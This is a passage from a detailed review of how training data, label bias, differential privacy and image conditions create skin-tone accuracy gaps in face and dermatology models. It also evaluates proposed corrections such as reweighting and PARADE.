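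Dullerud and colleagues also varied the imbalance in the car data and found that the gaps grew with it. A random forest had larger gaps than the control even at a 40 to 60 split. The experiment is therefore good evidence that scarcity in the first stage of training can cause gaps that last into the second.

The experiment is weaker evidence about skin tone in CelebA because it made whole classes rare. In CelebA, each celebrity is a class, and dark skin is a rare attribute that many celebrities could share. A dark-skinned celebrity may have as many photographs as anyone else.

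Results by plumage colour suggest that a rare attribute has less predictable effects than a rare class. Green, iridescent and olive birds each made up about half a percent or less of the photographs. The margin-loss model recognised every green and iridescent bird but only 66 percent of the olive ones, compared with 82 percent of all birds. A rare colour can make a species easier to identify if few other species share it. A group's size therefore doesn't determine how well a model does on it, though these results don't show that rare skin tones make people easier to recognise.

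### When the target labels are biased

CelebA's "Attractive" attribute shows how a skin-tone gap can arise from the target labels. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (Park and He, 2026) treats it as a record of annotators' subjective judgements. Researchers can correct mistakes in an attribute like "Smiling" by rechecking the photographs, but they have no independent standard of attractiveness to check against.

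*Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* compares the original "Attractive" labels for 84,602 CelebA photographs of women with the predictions of a ResNet-18 neural network trained without any correction for bias. The researchers trained the network five times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the photographs, so that every prediction came from a model that was not trained on that photograph.

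On average, the darker a woman's skin, the less often the annotators and the model labelled her attractive. When the researchers grouped women by both skin lightness and hue, one group's rate was about 20 percentage points below average. For women with the darkest skin (lightness L* below 43), the model gave the label significantly less often than the annotators did.

Adding images would not remove bias in the labels. If annotators call 60 percent of lighter-skinned women and 35 percent of darker-skinned women attractive, a model that reproduces their answers perfectly will have the same 25-point difference. Ten times as many photographs of darker-skinned women, labelled the same way, would only help the model learn the 35 percent rate more precisely. Measured against these labels, a perfect model would be 100 percent accurate for both groups, so an audit that compared only accuracy would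 not detect the difference.

The model could label darker-skinned women attractive less often than the annotators did for a different reason. Suppose it can't distinguish the women the annotators labeled attractive from the others. Its best estimate for each woman is then the annotators' rate for the whole group, 35 percent. If it applies the label only above 50 percent, it will label none of them attractive. More examples could help it distinguish between the women and bring its rate closer to the annotators', but they wouldn't make it less biased than the annotators were.

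The study didn't vary the number of dark-skinned women, so it can't show whether scarcity contributed to the amplification. It also doesn't isolate the effect of skin colour on the annotators. They may have rated dim or unflattering photographs lower, and the program that estimated skin tone may have labelled the skin in some of them as darker than it was. Age, make-up and photographic style could also differ with skin tone.

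Equal rates would not prove that the labels are fair either. Park and He found that annotators called women attractive more often than men, but that a group of traits associated with ageing and masculinity reduced women's odds much more than men's. They did not study skin tone, but annotators might similarly call light-skinned and dark-skinned women attractive equally often while accepting a narrower range of looks among dark-skinned women.

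### Privacy training and small groups

Some methods for protecting the people in a training set make scarcity more harmful. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of a computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *FFPDG*, give the standard definition. A procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results:

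Pr[A(X) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[A(X′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With an ε of 0.1, adding or removing one photograph can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.11. With an ε of 1, the limit is 2.72.

In ordinary neural network training, each photograph produces a gradient, which is a list of suggested adjustments to the network. To stay within this limit, private training usually clips every gradient to a maximum length and adds random noise to the total.

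Clipping gradients and adding noise both hurt rare groups more. For example, a training step might use 980 light-skinned faces and 20 dark-skinned ones. If the network already does better on the light-skinned faces, their gradients might each have a length of 0.5, while those of the dark-skinned faces have a length of 5. If all the gradients within a group point the same way, the groups' totals are 490 and 100. Clipping each gradient to a maximum length of 1 leaves the light-skinned total at 490 but cuts the dark-skinned total to 20. Noise with a typical size of 20 would then be as large as the dark-skinned faces' total contribution to that step.

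*Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) gives an example with handwritten digits in which 8s were rare. Differentially private training reduced accuracy by 7 percentage points on the common digits and 68 points on the 8s. Longer training did not close the gap.

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) trained face classifiers on 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people, with and without differential privacy. Differential privacy reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned faces. In another test, which divided people by age, gender and skin colour, the private model tended to be less accurate on smaller subgroups. The groups on which the non-private model did worst also lost the most accuracy when differential privacy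 was added.

Private training widened the gap relative to ordinary training, but the comparison does not show that the number of darker-skinned faces was responsible. The researchers kept that number at 500 and took those photographs from a different dataset. They also required an ITA above 80° for the lighter-skinned faces. Under the usual formula, this requires b* to be below about 9, which means very little yellow in the skin. The two groups may therefore have differed in tint and picture quality as well as in skin tone and number.

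*How unfair is private learning?* (2022) provides evidence about group size in CelebA, but not about skin tone. The researchers combined 11 yes/no attributes, such as "Eyeglasses", "Wavy Hair" and "Blurry", into up to 2,048 subgroups. They counted subgroups below a certain size as minorities and varied that size. The largest accuracy gap under private training was smaller when the subgroups were larger. The researchers compared different subgroups and did not add photographs to the same one.

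Cheng, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Fake It Until You Make It?*, studied a less direct use of differential privacy, in which a classifier trains on artificial photographs from a private image generator instead of real ones. According to *An Analysis of the Deployment of Models Trained on Private Tabular Synthetic Data* (2021), Cheng and colleagues found that this can increase disparities between subgroups. A likely reason is that a generator that has learned little about a rare group will produce poor images of it or none at all. Generating more images with the same generator would not supply the missing information.

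*An Analysis of the Deployment* also notes that the disadvantaged classes in such image studies are usually the rare ones, and attributes the disparities largely to this imbalance. Other data can be biased against a group that is not rare, and a remedy that addresses only rarity would not correct that bias. *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) studies privacy and fairness in face generators across several datasets and privacy levels.

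### Blur, brightness and other conditions

Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, looked for failures that appear only in certain combinations of demographic group and photo conditions. For example, a gender classifier might do well on older women and on blurry photographs but badly on blurry photographs of older women.

The researchers did not use skin-tone labels. Two of their datasets, FairFace and UTKFace, have race labels. CelebA has none, and its only record of skin colour is the yes/no attribute "Pale Skin". For CelebA, they used existing attributes such as "Blurry", eyeglasses, hats, facial hair and make-up as the conditions. For FairFace and UTKFace, they estimated illumination from image brightness and quality from sharpness, and divided each into low, medium and high.

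They trained two networks, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, to classify gender. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Network | All photographs | Worst single condition | Worst combined group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 98.9 | 89.3 (blurry) | 91.4 |
| CelebA | ViT-B/16 | 98.7 | 92.8 (eyeglasses) | 90.6 |
| FairFace | ResNet-50 | 92.8 | 83.4 (low quality) | 71.7 |
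| FairFace | ViT-B/16 | 93.0 | 87.9 (low quality) | 71.4 |
| UTKFace | ResNet-50 | 92.3 | 86.6 (bright) | 65.9 |
| UTKFace | ViT-B/16 | 93.7 | 90.7 (bright) | 74.2 |

Combining attributes revealed much larger failures on FairFace and UTKFace, but added little on CelebA. ResNet-50 was more accurate on the worst combined CelebA group than on blurry photographs as a whole, where its accuracy was 89.3 percent. If the audit had divided all the blurry photographs into groups, at least one would have had an accuracy that low or lower, so the combinations must have left out blur, or the worst groups were below the audit's minimum size.

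The groups in the last column seem to be small. An accuracy of 65.91 percent on UTKFace is consistent with 29 correct answers out of 44, and 91.43 percent on CelebA with 32 out of 35. The UTKFace failure is too large to be chance, although the group's true accuracy could be about 14 points higher or lower. The CelebA result is less convincing, because even if ResNet-50 were equally accurate on every group, at least one of 50 groups of 35 photographs would have three or more mistakes about a quarter of the time.

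The results show that picture conditions can affect accuracy a great deal, but they don't show how much those conditions contribute to skin-tone gaps. Brightness depends on skin tone as well as lighting, so the "high illumination" group may contain more light-skinned people. Aslam and colleagues would need skin-tone labels that don't depend on lighting to separate the effects of lighting and skin tone.

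They also tried several corrections and repeated the audit. Showing photographs from small groups more often during training left the worst-group accuracy on CelebA unchanged for both networks. However, this method only repeats existing photographs and doesn't add new people. Randomly changing the brightness, blur and noise of training photographs raised the transformer's worst-group accuracy on FairFace from 71.4 to 77.4 percent, but lowered it on CelebA from 90.6 to 89.6 percent.

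No correction worked best everywhere. The best corrections on CelebA raised worst-group accuracy by only one or two points. In groups this small, that may be a difference of one or two photographs. Aslam and colleagues trained each model with a single random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

### Which studies varied the size of a group

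The table separates the studies that changed the number of training images from those that observed a gap or changed something else.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Skin-tone measure |
|---|---|---|
| Dullerud and colleagues, CelebA | Training method; group sizes stayed fixed | Pixel colour |
| Dullerud and colleagues, birds and cars | Number of training images per class | None |
| *Fairness-Aware Grouping* | Nothing; they compared labels with predictions | Proprietary program |
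| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Privacy; the number of darker-skinned faces stayed fixed | ITA for lighter faces; a second dataset for darker faces |
| *How unfair is private learning?* | Privacy, and the size below which a group counted as a minority | None |
| Aslam and colleagues | Training method; the photographs stayed the same | None |

Only the bird and car experiment isolated the effect of scarcity, and it included no faces. To repeat it with skin tone, researchers could train the same model on 25, 50 and 100 dark-skinned celebrities, keeping the total number of people and the number of photographs per person fixed and matching the lighting between groups. They could then test each version on the same new faces. CelebA may have only about a hundred people in its darkest category, so researchers could make that group smaller but not much larger.

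## Effects on models trained on clinical images

Nobody has isolated the effect of the training set's skin tones on models trained on celebrity faces. For skin disease, Groh and colleagues changed the skin tones in the training set and measured the result when they released Fitzpatrick17k in 2021. Newer neural networks have overtaken the one they used, but their experiment is still the most direct evidence on the question.

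### Training on one range of skin types

Groh and colleagues trained VGG-16, a network that had already learned from everyday photographs, to recognise 114 skin conditions. In each of three runs, they trained it on two neighbouring skin types and tested it on the other four. In another run, they chose the training images at random from all types. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly. Random guessing would score 0.9 percent.

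| Training images | Type I | Type II | Type III | Type IV | Type V | Type VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types I–II (7,755) | – | – | 15.9 | 14.2 | 10.1 | 9.0 |
| Types III–IV (6,089) | 10.0 | 13.0 | – | – | 21.1 | 12.1 |
| Types V–VI (2,168) | 4.4 | 5.5 | 9.1 | 12.9 | – | – |
| Random selection (12,751) | 15.8 | 16.9 | 22.2 | 24.1 | 28.9 | 15.5 |

In each of the first three rows, the network did best on a skin type next to the ones it was trained on. The type V column is the most informative because its first two rows use the same 1,533 test photographs. On those photographs, training on types III and IV gave twice the accuracy of training on types I and II, even with 1,666 fewer images. On type IV skin, training on 2,168 images of types V and VI gave nearly as high an accuracy as training on 7,755 images of types I and II.

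Similarity between training and test images therefore mattered a great deal, but the images may have been similar in more than skin colour. Skin type varies with disease in this collection. The average skin type for a condition ranges from 1.8 for one form of basal cell carcinoma to 4.3 for pityriasis rubra pilaris, a rare scaling disease, and 25 of the 114 conditions have no type VI images. The network trained on types III and IV probably had more examples of the diseases common among the type V images. The atlases may also contain several photographs of the same patient. If raters labelled one photograph type IV and another type V, that patient would appear in both the training and the test images. This would happen mostly between neighbouring types.

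When the training images were chosen at random, accuracy on a skin type did not depend predictably on that type's share of the collection. Accuracy was highest on type V, which makes up less than a tenth of the images, and about the same on type VI as on type I, which has more than four times as many images. Groh and colleagues found no systematic pattern by skin type in this test or in three others that mixed the types. Accuracy varied much more between diseases, from zero on ten conditions to 93 percent on another. Accuracy on a skin type could therefore depend mainly on which diseases its images show.

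### A test with hardly any dark skin

In 2019, Kinyanjui and colleagues looked for a skin-tone gap in accuracy and reported no clear trend. They trained DenseNet201, another older network, to distinguish seven diagnoses in ISIC 2018 and 136 diseases in SD-136. They held out a fifth of the images for testing in each of ten random splits and compared accuracy across their eight ITA bins.

Overall accuracy was 87 percent on ISIC 2018 and 60 percent on SD-136. On ISIC 2018, the best-fit line for accuracy against ITA was flat. On SD-136, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points for each additional degree of ITA, with a 95 percent interval from 0.1 to 0.3. Kinyanjui and colleagues described this as no particular trend, but the interval excludes zero. Over the 45 degrees between the "dark" and "very light" cutoffs, the slope amounts to 9 percentage points higher accuracy on darker skin. The images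 with a low ITA may have shown more recognisable diseases, so the difference need not mean that dark skin itself made classification easier.

Neither result is strong evidence about people with dark skin, because most images in both collections had an ITA between 34.5° and 48°, which is light to intermediate. Kinyanjui and colleagues show the number of images of dark skin only in a chart, but Kalb and colleagues later concluded that ISIC 2018 probably has no skin of types IV to VI. A flat line for that dataset shows that accuracy was similar across shades of light skin. SD-136 has more images of dark skin, but each test set had only about 893 images, an average of fewer than one for each combination of disease and ITA bin. Kinyanjui and colleagues asked for more comprehensive data before anyone drew conclusions.

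### Diverse Dermatology Images

The Stanford researchers built Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) to provide the missing test of how models perform across skin tones. The dataset's three groups, skin types I–II, III–IV and V–VI, have broadly similar diagnoses, and models tested on it usually classify lesions as malignant or benign.

Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, tested leading models of the time on the DDI images. The area under the ROC curve was 29 to 40 percent lower than in the models' original results. A 40 percent fall would take a model from 0.90 to 0.54, barely better than guessing. The fall is measured between DDI as a whole and other collections, so it is not a gap between skin tones. Daneshjou and colleagues attribute it to uncommon diseases as well as to dark skin.

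The full study, *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), found that the models performed especially poorly on dark skin and uncommon diseases. The researchers then fine-tuned models on DDI by continuing their training with its images, and the performance gap between light and dark skin closed. In the earlier paper, they had tried robust training methods, which change how a network learns from the images it already has, but these could not correct the bias without diverse images.

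This is good evidence that the training images caused at least part of the gap, but it doesn't show what the models learned from the added images. Those came from the same collection as the test images, so the models could have learned that collection's cameras and unusual diseases as well as the appearance of dark skin. A researcher could test this by fine-tuning a model on an equal number of DDI images of light skin and checking whether the gap still closes.

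Later work suggests a smaller performance gap between skin tones than the drop on DDI might imply. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis from December 2025, pooled results from several studies and found that the area under the curve was 0.07 lower for darker skin. The meta-analysis attributes the difference largely to unbalanced training data, but pooling performance gaps from models that have already been trained can't identify what caused them.

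### Newer models on the same images

In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (September 2026), Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues tested four networks on DDI, three of them newer than the original study. Of these three, DermLIP and MONET were trained on skin images and accompanying text, and DINOv3 was trained on ordinary photographs. The fourth was a ResNet-50 that the researchers trained on dermoscopic images of cancers and moles.

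The researchers left the networks unchanged, trained a simple classifier on each network's embeddings for 70 percent of the patients, and tested it on the rest. Balanced accuracy, here the average of the accuracy on malignant and on benign lesions, differed by 10 to 18 percentage points between the best and worst skin-type groups. The cancer-trained network did worst on the lightest skin, while DINOv3 did worst on the darkest.

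These gaps may be mostly due to chance. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, and the gap between the best and worst groups' scores can't be negative, so random variation will push it above zero even if a model is equally accurate on every group. For example, a network that is right 70 percent of the time on each of three groups of 65 images would still show a gap of about 10 points on average. Kunwor and colleagues acknowledge that the test was too small for strong claims about the direction of the gaps.

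The results also don't show that newer networks have overcome the problem found in 2022. The classifiers were trained on DDI images, including images of dark skin, and the original researchers had already found that training on DDI closed the gap. A clinic that buys finished software doesn't get this benefit unless it trains the software on images of its own patients.

*Adapting Large Language Models to Mitigate Skin Tone Biases in Clinical Dermatology* (2025) reports that the diagnostic accuracy of SkinGPT-4, a language model that can interpret skin photographs, differed by 0.10 between the lightest and darkest skin tones. One dermatologist graded the output, so the difference could partly reflect that doctor's judgement.

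### Selfies with no detectable gap

Hartmann, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Do not smile when acquiring consumer selfies for multi-attribute skin profiling*, found no significant skin-tone gap in any of eight tests of networks they trained on selfies to assess cosmetic features for skincare advice. The networks scored acne, wrinkles, redness, sagging, pigment spots and pore size from 0 to 10, and judged whether shine and under-eye circles were present. The full collection had 3,203 usable participants, and each test set had 938 to 982 images. The researchers grouped the test images by ITA from the cheeks, which left only 28 to 47 images in the "dark" group, depending on the feature.

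A permutation test compared the images labeled "dark" with all the others. The test shuffles the labels among the images 10,000 times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. A difference that random shuffling often produces is weak evidence of a real gap. After a correction for running eight tests, the lowest p-value was 0.49, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

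The test included so few images of dark skin that it would have missed a sizeable disparity. For pore size, the average error was 3.00 points in the dark group and 2.55 in the rest, about 18 percent higher, but random shuffling produced a difference that large 15 percent of the time. Judging by these figures, the dark group's error would have had to be roughly a third higher to pass the strictest threshold in the corrected test. The largest difference was for pigment spots, where the error was lower for dark skin (1.65 against 2.23), and that difference wasn't significant either. Hartmann and colleagues warn that failing to detect a disparity does not confirm that none exists.

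More images would not fix everything, because some of the networks made larger errors on acne, pigment spots and pore size than a program that gives everyone the average score. A network that predicts pore size this poorly may be equally inaccurate on all skin tones.

The ITA groups may also be unreliable. The researchers judged 93.5 percent of the original participants to be Caucasian, but the "brown" and "dark" groups together made up 19 to 23 percent of the test images. Dim lighting probably put many of these images in the darker groups, so the comparison may partly be between dim and bright selfies.

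### Unfamiliar diseases

When a hospital uses software on a new population, the mix of diseases usually changes along with the mix of skin tones. If software trained on images of melanomas fails on a dark-skinned patient with eczema, the cause may be the skin tone, the eczema or both.

Kunwor and colleagues tried to measure the effects of skin tone and unfamiliar diseases separately. For skin tone, they used DDI, in which the diagnoses are broadly similar across skin tones. For unfamiliar diseases, they used SCIN, a collection with varied skin tones and mostly non-cancerous conditions, which they sorted into seven categories such as inflammation and infection. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, and the DDI gap in percentage points with its 95 percent interval.

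| Network | Cancers and moles, 8 categories | SCIN, 7 categories | DDI gap between skin-type groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-trained ResNet-50 | 62 | 21 | 14 (3–28) |
| DermLIP | 52 | 36 | 14 (3–26) |
| MONET | 52 | 34 | 10 (2–20) |
| DINOv3 | 47 | 31 | 18 (5–31) |

The cancer-trained network lost 41 points on SCIN, scoring not far above the 14 percent expected from guessing. Kunwor and colleagues checked whether it merely lacked the right answer categories. For each image, they found the ten others with the most similar embeddings and measured what share showed the same kind of condition. This share was 42 points above chance on cancers and moles, but only 6 points above chance on SCIN, compared with 23 for DermLIP. The network had therefore hardly learned to distinguish the conditions in SCIN.

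They conclude that disease mix matters more than skin tone, but the table clearly supports this only for the cancer-trained network. Guessing scores 50 percent on DDI's two categories and about 13 or 14 percent on the other tasks, so a 14-point gap on DDI covers more of the range between guessing and a perfect score than the same gap would elsewhere. On a scale where guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100, the fall on SCIN is 49 points for the cancer-trained network and 20 to 22 for the others, while the DDI gaps are 20 to 36 points. Chance inflates the DDI gaps, but the fall on SCIN also reflects a change from dermoscopic images to ordinary photographs, as well as the change in diseases.

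There is other evidence that unfamiliar diseases are a serious problem. According to Kunwor and colleagues, Rikhye and colleagues (2025) found that errors in a commercial remote-dermatology system were more closely related to the type of condition than to patients' demographics. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review from October 2026, describes an analysis of the 2019 ISIC challenge in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy fell from 82.0 percent on familiar kinds of images to 58.8 percent on a set closer to clinical practice. Diagnoses missing from the training data were especially hard.

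Disease and skin tone can also be hard to separate because the mix of cancers differs between populations. Acral lentiginous melanoma, which grows on the palms and soles and under the nails, accounts for a much larger share of melanomas in Black patients than in White patients. Doctors at a hospital in Seville told the Spanish newsroom Civio for *Mole or cancer?* (2025) that they diagnose about 150 melanomas a year, two or three of them acral. They removed the acral cases from the training set of their experimental software because the software failed when those cases were included, and they estimated that collecting enough locally would take about 50 years. Adding photographs of ordinary moles on dark skin would balance the skin tones in such a dataset but would not teach the software to recognise this cancer.

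### Biased outlines

Many models also learn to outline lesions from examples drawn by people. If those people draw less accurately on darker skin, a model can learn their mistakes even when the dataset has equal numbers of images of light and dark skin.

Parikh and colleagues tested this on faces, where they could control the errors. In CelebAMask-HQ, they left the men's outlines unchanged and shrank a chosen share of the women's. They scored a model's outlines against the correct ones by intersection over union, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. The gap between men and women was 5.5 points when half the women's outlines were wrong, 17.0 points when three quarters were and 21.0 points when all were. The photographs stayed the same, so the faulty outlines alone caused the increase.

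Measured against the faulty outlines, the gap fell from 11.4 points when half the outlines were wrong to 10.0 when three quarters were. To someone with only those outlines, the model would have seemed to become slightly fairer while the true gap tripled, because it was learning to reproduce the errors in the test outlines.

Most clinical collections have no correct outlines for comparison, so Parikh and colleagues developed a way to look for suspicious outlines. They train a model on part of a dataset, run it on the rest, and flag pixels where its confident predictions differ from the human outline. On the faces, the rate of flagged pixels among women rose from 3.1 percent when none of their outlines were shrunken to 15.0 percent when half were, while the men's rate stayed near 3 percent. The signal weakened when all the women's outlines were wrong, because the model then learned the errors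 as if they were correct.

Parikh and colleagues applied the same check to IMA++, a set of 2,394 dermoscopic images with outlines from two to five people each. The suspected error rate was 13.9 percent for lighter skin and 27.2 percent for darker skin, where the human outlines tended to be smaller than the model's. The gap could mean that people outline lesions less accurately on darker skin, but a model that is worse at finding lesions on darker skin would also disagree more often with correct outlines. Parikh and colleagues say that their measure can reflect model errors and harder images as well as annotation mistakes. Their "darker" group included nothing darker than tan skin, so the result doesn't extend to brown or black skin.

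### Wrong diagnoses in the reference labels

Errors in the diagnoses can similarly create or hide a gap. Many collections use a doctor's reading of the photograph as the diagnosis, and in the DDI study, dermatologists also did worse on dark skin and on uncommon diseases. DDI avoids this problem because its diagnoses come from biopsies.

Diagnostic errors in the reference labels can distort comparisons of a model's accuracy across skin tones. If the labels come from doctors who correctly diagnosed 90 percent of the light-skinned patients in a dataset and 80 percent of the dark-skinned ones, a model that was always right would score 90 percent on light skin and 80 percent on dark skin, a false gap of 10 points. A model that repeated all the doctors' diagnoses, including the mistakes, would score 100 percent on both.

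### Quantus Skin in the Basque Country

Hospitals sometimes choose software before anyone has tested it by skin tone. Civio investigated one such case in *¿Lunar o cáncer?* (June 26, 2025). Osakidetza, the Basque public health service, was preparing to use Quantus Skin, a program that estimates the risk that a lesion is cancerous. General practitioners would send the estimate and the photograph to hospital dermatologists to help them decide which patients to see first.

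Osakidetza awarded the developer, Transmural Biotech, a 1.6 million euro contract for medical-image software in 2022. The contract required the software to detect at least 85 percent of cases and clear at least 85 percent of healthy ones. In a later study by dermatologists at the Ramón y Cajal hospital and researchers at Complutense University, both in Madrid, Quantus Skin detected 38 of 55 melanomas (69.1 percent) and raised false alarms on 35 of 177 harmless lesions. With only 55 melanomas, the margin of error on the detection rate is about 12 points, but even the upper end of the estimate is below 85 percent.

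The study argued that a screening tool should limit false alarms, even if it misses more cancers, to keep specialists' waiting lists short. Dermatologists whom Civio consulted disagreed. Josep Malvehy, who directs the skin cancer unit at Hospital Clínic in Barcelona, said he would expect such a tool to detect at least 92 to 94 percent of melanomas, because a missed melanoma can be fatal.

Transmural Biotech had trained the program on just over 56,000 ISIC images, mostly of fair-skinned patients, and then on images of 513 patients at Ramón y Cajal, all white. The Madrid study did not examine performance by skin colour, which it lists as a main limitation. The 31 percent miss rate is therefore evidence of poor overall performance, not of a skin-tone gap. Civio expects the program to do even worse on dark skin, which is reasonable given the DDI results but remains untested.

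David Fernández Rodríguez, the company's chief executive, blamed the poor results on photographs that did not follow the program's instructions, and said reliability improved after proper cropping. Civio points out that participants in the Madrid study included dermatologists who specialise in photographing suspicious lesions. Fernández Rodríguez confirmed that the training images showed "Caucasian males and females" and said he was offering "a tool, with its limitations".

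Osakidetza said in February 2025 that the program had passed validation, but later told Civio that it was still testing the program and would decide based on the results. The program's entry in the Basque government's catalogue of algorithms states that no measures to promote equality are necessary. At the start of 2025, more than 60,000 people from the Maghreb and sub-Saharan Africa lived in the region.

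## Correcting for small subgroups

Researchers who can't get more photographs of dark-skinned people can give existing ones more weight in training, change which features a model learns, adjust the model's output or generate artificial photographs. Most of these corrections rely on skin-tone labels, so errors in the labels affect them.

### Repeating and weighting images

Oversampling shows a model the photographs from a small group more often. Inverse-frequency weighting shows every photograph equally often, but multiplies its contribution to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. On average the two have the same effect. With N photographs in K groups, each photograph in a group of size N<sub>g</sub> gets the weight:

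w = N/(K × N<sub>g</sub>)

Suppose a program labels 100 of 10,000 faces "darkest" and the rest "other". If the two groups are given equal total weight, each of the 100 photographs has a weight of 50 and each of the others about 0.5, so the 100 go from 1 percent of the total weight to 50 percent. With 20 photographs per celebrity, the 100 may show only five people, and half of the training would depend on their faces. If 40 of the 100 are dim photographs of lighter-skinned people, those mislabeled photographs go from 0.4 percent of the total weight to 20 percent.

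A milder version divides by the square root of the group's size. In the example, the "darkest" group would then have 9 percent of the weight and its mislabelled photographs just under 4 percent. *FairGen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system for generating balanced medical images, uses both versions, and the paper warns that extreme oversampling may introduce noise. The system also raises the weight of groups that the model has not yet learned well. Mislabelled and blurry images are also hard to learn, so this can further increase their influence.

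Another common scheme weights each image by the expected share of its combination of skin type and diagnosis, divided by the actual share. The expected share assumes that skin type and diagnosis are unrelated, so if 10 percent of images show dark skin and 20 percent show melanoma, 2 percent should show melanoma on dark skin. If only 0.5 percent do, each of those images gets a weight of 4.

*Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* tested this scheme with three networks on HAM10000, the collection used in ISIC 2018. The test set had four images in the darkest category. With the weights, ResNet50 classified three of them correctly instead of one, MobileNetV2 one instead of two, and a vision transformer two instead of one. Four images are too few to support a conclusion, and they may not show dark skin, since Kalb and colleagues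 found that ISIC 2018 probably contains no images of dark skin.

Dullerud and colleagues tried oversampling on larger groups, with little success. When they oversampled rare plumage colours, the accuracy gap between the six best-recognised and six worst-recognised colours fell from 15.3 to 14.3 points, but overall accuracy also fell, from 81.5 to 80.2 percent. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, with embeddings from ArcFace, the gap by race rose from 3.8 to 7.0 points. They oversampled only when training the final classifier, after the network had learned its features from unbalanced photographs, so these results don't show what oversampling from the start of training would do.

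### PARADE

PARADE, short for partial attribute de-correlation, changes the features themselves. Dullerud and colleagues give the network two output layers. One produces the usual identity embedding. The other produces a skin-tone embedding, in which photographs from the same skin-tone category should be close together. Training then makes the two embeddings less related, and the researchers discard the skin-tone layer before using the network. The full loss is:

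L = L<sub>identity</sub> + α × L<sub>skin</sub> − ρ × c

Here c measures how strongly the two embeddings are correlated. A small extra network is trained to find the strongest correlation between them, while a reversed training signal changes the embeddings to weaken it. A larger ρ strengthens this effect. The embeddings are only partly de-correlated because the two layers share the rest of the network, which still has to learn something about skin tone to reduce L<sub>skin</sub>. For CelebA, Dullerud and colleagues chose an α of 0.1 and a ρ of 1,000 because these values gave the best worst-group performance in their search.

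The table compares PARADE with standard training on CelebA, using margin loss. Overall results are percentages and gaps are percentage points.

| Measure | Standard | PARADE |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@1, all photographs | 92.2 | 88.5 |
| Recall@1 gap | 12.2 | 8.5 |
| Classifier accuracy, all photographs | 83.1 | 69.2 |
| Classifier accuracy gap | 8.2 | 13.1 |
| Classifier precision gap | 10.0 | 14.6 |

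PARADE narrowed the gap in retrieval but widened the gaps in the classifier trained on the embeddings. Dullerud and colleagues attribute this to type VI, the darkest category, which makes up less than 1 percent of CelebA. With so few examples, the network probably couldn't learn what besides skin tone makes two of these faces similar, and PARADE's de-correlation stopped it from relying on skin tone. Without type VI, the accuracy gap in their results shrinks from 1.8 points to 1.1, which fits this explanation. They suggest combining PARADE with oversampling.

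The narrower retrieval gap didn't help dark-skinned people either, because it came from a larger drop in results for lighter skin. Recall@1 for type I, the lightest category, fell from 85.8 to 73.8 percent. If the standard network did about as well on type III as on type II, the published gaps imply that average recall@1 for types IV to VI also fell, from about 78 to 76 percent. On the same assumption, classifier accuracy for type VI fell from about 61 to 30 percent.

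Dullerud and colleagues call the drop in overall performance slight, which is hard to reconcile with a 14-point fall in classifier accuracy. With ArcFace instead of margin loss, PARADE did not reduce accuracy, but the retrieval gap grew from 12.8 to 13.5 points.

### Weighting images by how rare their skin tone is

The HAM10000 study also proposes a form of weighting without skin-type categories, which works as follows:

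1. It masks the lesion and hair and computes ITA for every remaining pixel.
2. It counts how many pixels fall into each one-degree bin, giving a histogram for each image, and takes the median of all the training histograms as a reference.
3. It measures the distance between each image's histogram and the reference.
4. It estimates how common each distance is among the training images and gives images at rarer distances more weight.

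If f is the estimated density of training images at a given distance, the weight is:

w = 1 − (f − f<sub>min</sub>)/(f<sub>max</sub> − f<sub>min</sub>)

Suppose f ranges from 0.2 to 4.2. An image at the rarest distance, where f is 0.2, gets a weight of 1, and an image at a distance where f is 3.2 gets 0.25. Images at the most common distance, where f is 4.2, get a weight of 0, so the most typical images contribute nothing.

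This avoids arbitrary cutoffs, but a rare ITA histogram doesn't always mean a rare skin tone. Very light skin, very dark skin and ordinary skin in odd lighting can all be equally far from the reference. Within the lightest category, the researchers estimated that ResNet50's accuracy fell by about 20 percent between ITA values of 60° and 120°, and they treated the sparse upper end as a neglected minority. But an angle above 90° requires a negative b*, which means the picture is bluish. The researchers acknowledge that HAM10000's creators had adjusted the brightness and hue of the images, which may have distorted the skin tones.

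They judged the method by the correlation between the number of training images at each distance and accuracy on test images at that distance. A correlation near zero would mean that rare skin tones no longer did worse. Eleven distance measures and three networks gave 33 comparisons. The correlation moved closer to zero in 14, moved further away in 18, and stayed the same in one.

The researchers nevertheless describe the improvement as consistent. The best result was for ResNet50 with the Wasserstein distance, where the correlation went from −0.434 to −0.002. They recommend fidelity similarity, the only measure whose correlation moved closer to zero on all three networks, but on MobileNetV2 it only went from −0.152 to −0.150. Choosing the best of eleven measures after seeing the results also makes it likely that the chosen measure did well partly by chance.

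### Choosing groups that expose bias

FairGroups, the program from *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, searches for the most revealing cutoffs and can find subgroups that fixed groups miss. The usual division into four groups by lightness and hue would have hidden the women whose "Attractive" rate was about 20 points below average, because the fixed group in the same part of the colour range had a rate close to average.

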